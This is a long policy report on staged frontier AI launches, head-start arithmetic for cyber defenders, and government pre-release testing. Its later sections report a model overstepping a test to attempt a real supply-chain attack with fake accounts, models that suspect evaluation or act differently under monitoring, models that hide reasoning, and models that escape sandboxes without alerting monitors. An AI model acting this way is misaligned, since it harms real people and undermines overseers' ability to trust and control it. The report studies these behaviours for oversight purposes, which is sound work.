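Governments want early access for their own use as well as to protect the public. They have their own networks to defend, and their armed forces and intelligence services could use a strong hacking model against other countries. A government could buy the model after launch, but by then its adversaries could often buy it too.

The conflict is sharpest for an agency such as the NSA, which protects sensitive American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If the NSA finds a flaw in widely used software while testing a model, it can tell the software's developer so the flaw can be fixed, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign networks. The US government already has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but makes most of these decisions in secret.

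Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm if someone steals the tool that exploits it. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool for Windows that, according to Microsoft, they had stolen from the NSA. Criminals and governments soon obtained it, and within weeks it was spreading the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it.

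Suppose an agency asks for 50 of the 1,000 flaws in the head-start example to stay unpatched. Once attackers have the model, those flaws add 50 flaw-days of exposure every day. After 80 days they have added 4,000 flaw-days, as much as the total that remained after a 30-day head start.

An agency that wants to use a model offensively might also favor a longer delay, because it would have the model for longer before its adversaries do. Or it might be lenient with a lab whose cooperation it needs. Such agencies still have a place in testing, since they have some of the best hackers and most of the classified knowledge. But these conflicts of interest are a good reason to let a civilian body such as CAISI run the tests, to limit how long a delay can last, and to require that flaws found in testing be reported to the developers who can fix them. The NSA's role in deciding which models count as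 covered makes civilian control of testing harder in the United States.

### How soon open and foreign models catch up

A head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model from any source, and recent estimates put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that the best open model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general capability, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

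If the cyber estimate applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open equivalent would arrive in October or November. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. A lag of this size leaves room for a 30-day head start. An open model arriving on day 10 is a pessimistic case for the leading lab, though more realistic for a lab that is catching up.

The effect of a delay on closed models' lead over open ones depends on how the developers of open models make progress. If they work independently, their next model arrives on the same date regardless, and a 30-day delay uses up about a seventh of a lead of six to seven months. If they rely on distilling the leading closed models, they cannot start until those models are available, so the delay holds them back too. Both are probably true to some extent.

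Many of the strongest open models come from China, where American officials have no practical way to require early access. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) discusses Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the start-up Moonshot AI announced in July. Moonshot reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies tend to publish benchmarks that favor their models, so Kimi K3 may be further behind than these results suggest, but it came out only weeks after Fable 5.

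Early access to American models cannot keep a capability out of circulation for long, so the warning it gives officials is useful only if defenders can fix a lot in the meantime.

### Defenders who have to wait

In practice only selected organisations get the model early, but the calculation so far assumes that all defenders do. Suppose half of the 1,000 flaws are in software whose developers are outside the selected group, and that developers inside and outside the group can each fix a total of 10 flaws a day. A 30-day head start reduces the exposure of those inside from 12,500 flaw-days to 2,000, while those outside still have 12,500. Total exposure falls by 42%, compared with 84% if all defenders had the head start.

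In this example the outsiders are no worse off than if everyone had received the model together, because attackers have to wait too. They would be worse off if attackers were already using something else. The attackers British officials described in the autumn used cheap open models and old weaknesses, and a small company had to defend itself against them without access to the best tools.

A lab can reduce this drawback by giving more defenders access, as Anthropic did in October with its three access tiers. But Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts still see repair as the bottleneck. More access would do little for a volunteer maintainer who already has more reports than they have time to read.

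### What happens before there is any release

A review shortly before launch comes too late for some risks, because the lab's own staff are already using the model. If the model makes a harmful mistake in the code that trains or monitors later models, or an employee misuses it, delaying or blocking the release won't prevent the damage.

Theft is another example, because attackers get the head start if someone steals the weights while the lab is still testing the model. Suppose they have the model for 30 days before defenders begin to repair the 1,000 flaws. All of the flaws stay open for those 30 days, which adds 30,000 flaw-days to the original 25,000 and more than doubles the exposure. A government that knows only the planned launch date has no reason to suspect anything.

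Anderljung and colleagues proposed risk assessments before training as well as before deployment, which would bring officials in much earlier. But the earlier officials test a model, the less finished it is, and the less they learn about the version customers will use. They would also see more of the lab's commercial secrets and have to protect them. When a lab uses a model internally, officials would probably gain more from knowing how the lab guards the weights and what it allows the model to do unsupervised than from spending a few weeks testing a version that the lab is about to replace.

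## How the leading labs now stage a launch

By late 2026 the leading American labs had put several steps between finishing a model and selling it to everyone. Typically, a lab first tests the model internally and decides which safeguards it needs. It then lets outsiders and governments test the model, gives it to selected partners, and opens it to the public with filters in place. Monitoring continues after the public release. The steps overlap, and a lab may skip or repeat one.

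### Who can stop a launch

The internal tests compare the model with thresholds the lab wrote itself, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 or OpenAI's "High" rating. A model that crosses a threshold can still go on sale, but the lab has promised to put stronger safeguards in place first. The lab also decides whether those safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.

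| Step | Who decides | What could stop or delay the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The lab, using its own thresholds | A dangerous skill that current safeguards do not cover |
| Choice of safeguards | The lab's leadership | Filters that are too easy to bypass |
| Outside and government testing | The lab chooses most of the testers and weighs their findings | A finding the lab accepts as serious, or pressure from officials |
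| Selected partners | The lab, reportedly with US government approval since July 2026 | Officials' refusal to approve partners |
| General release | The lab | Weak safeguards, too little computing capacity, or a government order |
| Monitoring | The lab | Misuse or a jailbreak serious enough to justify withdrawing the model |

Outside testers appear in only one row, and they have no veto there.

### Mythos Preview, for partners only

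When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days and said it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

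The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. "I can live with that," he wrote. He found the risks credible and thought trusted teams needed the extra time.

Anthropic planned to try its new filters on a weaker model before relying on them for a stronger one, and it used Claude Opus 4.7 for this. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* links to a report that the company had also experimented with specifically reducing that model's hacking skills. A faulty filter does less damage on a model with fewer dangerous capabilities. Iterative deployment follows the same reasoning, but here Anthropic kept the most capable model out of the experiment.

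On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but the same announcement predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of them.

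### Fable 5, for everyone

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered such a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards.

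Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse in users' requests. If a classifier flags a request as related to hacking, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to distil the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) argues that an answer from a weaker model is far more useful than a refusal.

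In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because Mythos 5 had outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps with gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

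The evidence that the filters worked was good but incomplete. Testers in a public bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. An outside partner tried harmful cyber requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But these were single requests, and a determined attacker would invent new techniques and keep trying over many turns. UK AISI's result seems the most informative, because it made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief first round of testing.

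Anthropic launched anyway. It thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before they were widely used. It relied on monitoring to make up for the weaknesses it expected in the filters, and began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Three days after the launch, the US government forced both models offline over a jailbreak.

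On 2 June, Anthropic said that releasing such a model would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. It described the challenge as making them both strong and precise. On 9 June, it called its safeguards robust enough, but it had accepted ones that were strong and imprecise so that it could release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could.

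Part of Fable 5's staged rollout was due to limited computing capacity rather than danger. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June. After that, Anthropic planned to charge for it separately until it had enough capacity to include it in the normal plans again.

### What users objected to

Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could vary widely between users. A biologist paying for Fable 5 might get Opus 4.8 most of the time, while a novelist might never encounter a filter. Hyperdimensional reported that people liked the model but broadly thought its guardrails were far too strict.

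Mowshowitz was annoyed that the filters kept him from asking Fable 5 about its own system card, but he defended the release. He argued that ordinary users had never had the option of an unfiltered Mythos, so the realistic alternative was getting Opus all of the time rather than 5% of the time. This argument is convincing for most customers, but less so for biologists, who gained little from the launch.

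Another safeguard drew stronger objections because users could not tell when it was active. In a narrow set of cases, when someone asked for help developing frontier models, the system altered the request and steered Fable 5 towards a worse answer. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card but did not tell users when it happened. Mowshowitz reported that, after a strongly negative reaction, the company replaced the hidden safeguard within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records a revision on 11 June. The hidden version was unfair to customers and could also have misled outsiders measuring what the model could do.

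Anthropic has since loosened some restrictions. It updated Fable 5's biology filters to substantially reduce false alarms, and adjusted its safety measures again with Fable 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the new way to launch models, with labs having to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model.

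### Fable 5.2, and a head start that depends on filters

By September, Anthropic was treating the two-version launch as routine. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them two configurations of one model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. For most applications, Opus 4.8 still answers flagged cyber requests, while Opus 5 now answers flagged biology requests.

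After the April launch, Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could use any model of its class. In June and November, by contrast, Anthropic released the restricted and public versions on the same day. Some customers and testers had early access, but the main difference between defenders and everyone else was now which filters applied to them, rather than when they got the model.

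If the filters hold, this is better for defenders than a delay, because attackers never get the dangerous skills from that model. But if someone finds a universal jailbreak on the first day and keeps it secret, defenders have almost no head start. A lab that launches this way relies on its filters and on noticing quickly when they fail.

But the monitoring has gaps. Many businesses want a provider to keep none of their data, which conflicts with the 30-day rule that Anthropic introduced in June. Anthropic is preparing a system that will monitor requests and answers for misuse while storing them on the customer's infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention or that monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These customers are probably less risky than anonymous ones, but someone who stole one of their accounts would be harder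 to catch.

### OpenAI's Daybreak, GPT-6 and Gemini 4

OpenAI runs a partner programme called Daybreak that resembles Glasswing. The companies originally decided for themselves whom to admit. In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which organisations could use new models from either company, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The report, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relied on two people familiar with the matter. The White House called participation voluntary. If the report is right, the labs now share with the government a step they created to keep control of their own models.

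OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to restrict access. It released GPT-5.5 widely but began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. With GPT-6, it seems to have put its strongest hacking skills in a separate model, since Anthropic's November comparison lists a "GPT-6 Cyber" alongside the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of simulated cyberattacks and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two models attempted different tasks, so the scores do not show which is better at hacking.

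The two companies also described their responsibilities differently. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, and that it would take steps to make this possible. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The positions are compatible, but OpenAI's gives a lab less reason to hold back before a government asks it to.

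As a Glasswing partner, Google could use a competitor's restricted model to secure its own software, and its Gemini 4 now competes with that model's successors. Anthropic's comparison includes Gemini 4 Carbon's scores on coding and office work but no Google scores for cyberattacks or protein design. Google's thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, give it a similar basis for deciding when a model needs more protection. But thresholds do not guarantee that outsiders can check the results before a launch. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was published late.

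### Evaluators inside the labs

Most outside testers get brief access to a model, under conditions the lab sets. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies, where the evaluators can also look at how the labs train, use and guard their models.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

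OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If a launch is imminent, a delay could matter more than a redaction, because a finding published after the launch cannot inform the decision to release. More organisations are looking at OpenAI's work than at Anthropic's, but METR's position at Anthropic appears closer to an employee's.

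On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Four days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its first new model since the report, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) noted. METR can publish an assessment but cannot delay a launch.

Karpf (2026) had made this objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first proposed embedded evaluators. Karpf argued that bank examiners influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and that METR has no such power behind it. Evaluators who publish can still embarrass a lab or give officials a reason to act. But they depend on the lab for access, and a lab that disliked their conclusions could decline to renew the arrangement.

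### Anthropic's pauses of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published an essay proposing laws for frontier AI and listing voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. The company had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

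Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

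The release pause may not hurt Anthropic much at first. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about 10 weeks after that. At that pace, the next version would be due in late January or early February, so a pause that ended by then might delay nothing. The pause would hurt more if the classifiers took until summer to improve. Anthropic decides when they are good enough, as it did for Fable 5 in June.

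A pause on general release also does not stop Anthropic's staff from using a new model, and it could widen the gap between what the lab has and what outsiders have seen. The 14-day wait addresses part of this problem by limiting one internal use of a model that may still be months from release.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thought this was a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later training run benefits from six more weeks of improvements.

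The group expected a larger effect from the 14-day wait, provided Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. The wait would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The group estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

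The delay to the second milestone is longer because waits accumulate over several generations of models. The total delay is still shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one waits. The mathematician Olle Häggström assumed six more generations of Claude on the way to much more powerful AI, so 14-day waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by only 37 days. These estimates are uncertain, and the two sets are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

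Critics thought the measures were far too weak. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. Lifland was more positive, calling the wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer one, though he favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement.

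If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than delaying a capability by three days. Anthropic reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but that number does not show how close a capable thief would have come to stealing the weights before the fixes, or would come now.

### How far the practice has spread

More labs have voiced support than have adopted the practice, and their endorsements don't commit them to particular steps in a launch. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's xAI endorsed Amodei's call within a day of his first essay on slowing down, published in September. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented.

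xAI and Meta do have written policies. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets a limit on how often a model may answer dangerous requests, which it can test before release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) provides that the company will not release a model it rates as high-risk until it has reduced the risk. These cover the internal steps of a staged launch. They do not amount to a period in which selected defenders use a model before the public, as in Glasswing.

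Developers of open-weight models can use only some of the steps. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai could test a model internally, invite outsiders to test it, and let defenders use it for a month before publishing the weights. After publication they could not filter or monitor requests to other people's copies, so they would have to decide beforehand whether the model is safe to release without those safeguards, which Anthropic relies on.

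A careful lab can achieve only so much alone, because a rival may release a similar model without safeguards against misuse, as Anthropic warned in June.

### Why a lab would hold back

Anthropic had good safety reasons to restrict Mythos Preview, and doing so probably cost it sales, since OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 widely for much of that time. But some restrictions also serve its business. The distillation filter keeps Fable's abilities out of models with weaker safeguards, and it also keeps competitors from copying Fable. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's reluctance to help others build frontier models might be partly competitive, but he still considered it legitimate.

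The November pauses are harder to judge. Anthropic announced them eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. The shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the pauses to do the business much harm, though this does not prove that the pauses were insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had argued in September that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself, and he observed elsewhere that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

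Every American lab also has a political reason to be cautious. After the government took Fable 5 offline in June, Hyperdimensional concluded that a frontier lab needed explicit approval from officials in practice, whatever the written policy said. A lab that consults officials and limits early access has less to fear from a sudden order, even if its managers think the model is safe.

A lab's motives for holding back affect how long it will do so. A lab that wants to please officials may stop holding back when the officials change, and one that worries about danger may give way if a less careful rival takes its customers. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for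 slowing everyone down together.

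## How government testers examine an unreleased model

CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government testers, can examine a model before its release only if the lab that built it agrees. Most of the large American labs now do, though getting them to agree took about two and a half years. The testers still have less time with a new model than the lab's own staff and know less about how the lab made it.

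### From a promise at Bletchley Park to signed agreements

In November 2023 the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together. The UK government announced that governments had accepted a role in making sure models are tested externally, so that companies would no longer be solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. Governments also hoped to build their own testing teams and share results with each other.

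This was a political statement, and a lab that ignored it faced no penalty. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading labs had still not let the British institute test a model before launch. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June.

Next, in August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, signed written agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called these agreements the first of their kind. They were memoranda of understanding with no legal force, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

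Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST disclosed at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). Its absence was a significant gap because Meta has published the weights of several of its models, and only a test done before the weights are released can change what people get.

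### What the lab hands over

Outsiders know the terms of the agreements only in outline, because NIST's May announcement does not reproduce the text. The agreements cover information sharing and allow tests in classified settings. They also let staff from other parts of government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work with UK AISI in a similar way, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

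Secrecy also affects the results that testers publish. In December 2026 UK AISI published figures for a model it identified only by the codename DERWENT, without disclosing who owned it, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported. Codenames let testers publish findings about the newest models without breaking a lab's confidence, but customers can't use those findings to decide which product to trust.

Once the lab and the testers agree on terms, the lab supplies the model, often with reduced safeguards or none. Testing a model without full safeguards gives a better idea of what someone could do with stolen weights or a jailbreak. To test the safeguards, the testers need a version with the filters the public will face, which the lab may still be adjusting in the last days before launch.

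The time allowed varies, and neither government regularly publishes it. When the American and British institutes tested models together in late 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources were limited and that with more of either they might have found more. UK AISI had only a brief first round of testing on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but a window of two or three weeks is too short for a trial like the one that put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

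Testers normally query the model through the lab's servers and do not get the weights. They therefore usually cannot test whether a little extra training would bring out a dangerous skill, though someone who stole the weights could do this training. Testers do not normally get the training data either, so it is hard for them to check whether the model has already seen their test questions. They also see little of how the lab's own staff use the model, though the private assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see some of this.

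### Tasks that software can mark

Testers usually begin with tasks that have a checkable answer, because software can run these many times and count the successes. These tasks include sets of questions and "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

In an early example from late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of only four challenges. The institutes also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Sonnet, and in most cases these got past its built-in safeguards.

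Challenges of this size soon became too easy for models, so testers moved to longer ones, such as UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Long tasks are more realistic, but each attempt takes a lot of computing, so testers run fewer. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version in 6 of 10, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate.

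| Successes in 10 attempts | Range of true success rates that would fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The ranges for 3 and 6 successes overlap so much that the apparent doubling could be luck. The top row matters more for safety, since a model that fails all ten attempts might still succeed fairly often. Even an unreliable tool can serve an attacker who can retry, because a 10% chance of success per attempt gives an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

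Even with unlimited attempts, a test of this kind mostly sets a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that fails to break into the network might succeed with better instructions, better software tools or a larger computing budget than the testers gave it. After release, thousands of customers will spend months improving the instructions and tools, and some will get more out of the model than the testers did. A high score, however, may overstate what a model could do to a well-run company. The 40 challenges of 2024 were public, so the solutions could have been in a model's training data, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

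### People who try to break the safeguards

Testers also employ experts who attack the model by hand, because finding a new jailbreak takes more imagination than answering a set question. By late 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was getting harder. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Protection still varied from company to company.

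As safeguards improve, testers will have to search for longer before finding nothing is good evidence that no jailbreak exists. Suppose that a universal jailbreak now takes seven hours of expert work, and that safeguards improve by another factor of 40. Finding one would then take about 280 hours. Two experts working full-time for two weeks have 160 hours between them, so they would probably miss a jailbreak that a criminal group with no deadline could find.

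When the experts find a fault, they report it to the lab privately, because publishing the method would give it to attackers. The labs have described some of these reports in general terms after fixing the faults. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

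In the same month, Anthropic described a more extensive repair. After government testers found a universal jailbreak against its filters, the company restructured the system rather than blocking only that method. Restructuring is usually more valuable because a jailbreak tends to have many similar variants, and a patch for one may leave the others working.

When testers report a dangerous capability rather than a weakness in the safeguards, the lab can strengthen the filters, give fewer users access or postpone the launch. Because the reports are private, outsiders mostly hear about findings that the lab accepted and acted on, and rarely learn whether it rejected others.

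### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that its own tests had gone wrong. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with Anthropic's cyber safeguards disabled. Selected partners had been using the model since June, so this was not strictly a pre-release test, but the institute used its usual set-up. The testers allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it.

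Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. The model submitted such code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI (2026) concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm but was serious.

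UK AISI published a report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how the institute designs them. AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October.

These precautions seem clearly right, but they can make a test underestimate the model further. The testers had allowed internet access to make the exercise realistic, and a model that cannot look things up or fetch tools may perform worse than it would for an attacker.

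The incident also shows why the number of runs matters. A behaviour that occurs in 9 of 43 runs is hard to miss, but one that occurs in 1 run out of 100 has about a 65% chance of not appearing in 43 runs. Once millions of people are using the model, even a behaviour that rare would occur every day if the task were a common one.

### Models that suspect a test

The investigation of the incident revealed a problem that more test runs cannot solve. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation to find out why the model had behaved as it did. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated as part of the test. When the researchers asked it directly, it often said that an attack would harm real people, and then attacked anyway in the same situation. Models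 from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

The model could apparently give the right answer when asked directly. This counts against the mildly reassuring interpretation that it attacked people because it mistakenly believed they were fictional, and might behave well if it knew the truth. In any case, the maintainer in July was real, whatever the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it suspects a simulation.

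Testers worry at least as much about the opposite error. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, in which case good results would be weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

Models now very commonly recognize that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. AISI also reported that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

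The 96% figure counts how often the model considered the possibility that it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or acted on that conclusion. The figure would also mean less if the model raised the same question just as often in real work. To learn how much the suspicion matters, testers need to compare the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, but at 96% only about four in every 100 runs would be of the second kind.

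Testers can partly overcome this problem by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is how they knew about the suspicion. But the same study, published on 2 December, found that this evidence is becoming less dependable. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing anything could also plan something undesirable without testers seeing it in the written reasoning.

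In another experiment, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment does not show how often a model would hide something without being told to.

The institute tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, without alerting a monitoring program that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected of the simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. The rate was 32% for DERWENT and below 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 adds that the institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and that the 45% figure excludes the 64% of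 runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated series of actions.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Pre-release testers already have to treat a failed task as weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. They may therefore increasingly have to treat good conduct in a test as weak evidence of good conduct outside it.

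### CAISI's money and independence

Better tests need more staff and computing power, and CAISI, the American tester, is short of both. Third Way's memo put its budget at $15 million a year, while a more recent Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put it at $10 million. The lower figure is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million. On either figure, the United States has most of the leading labs but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. Sexton notes that organisations from across the political spectrum consider CAISI understaffed, and OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money.

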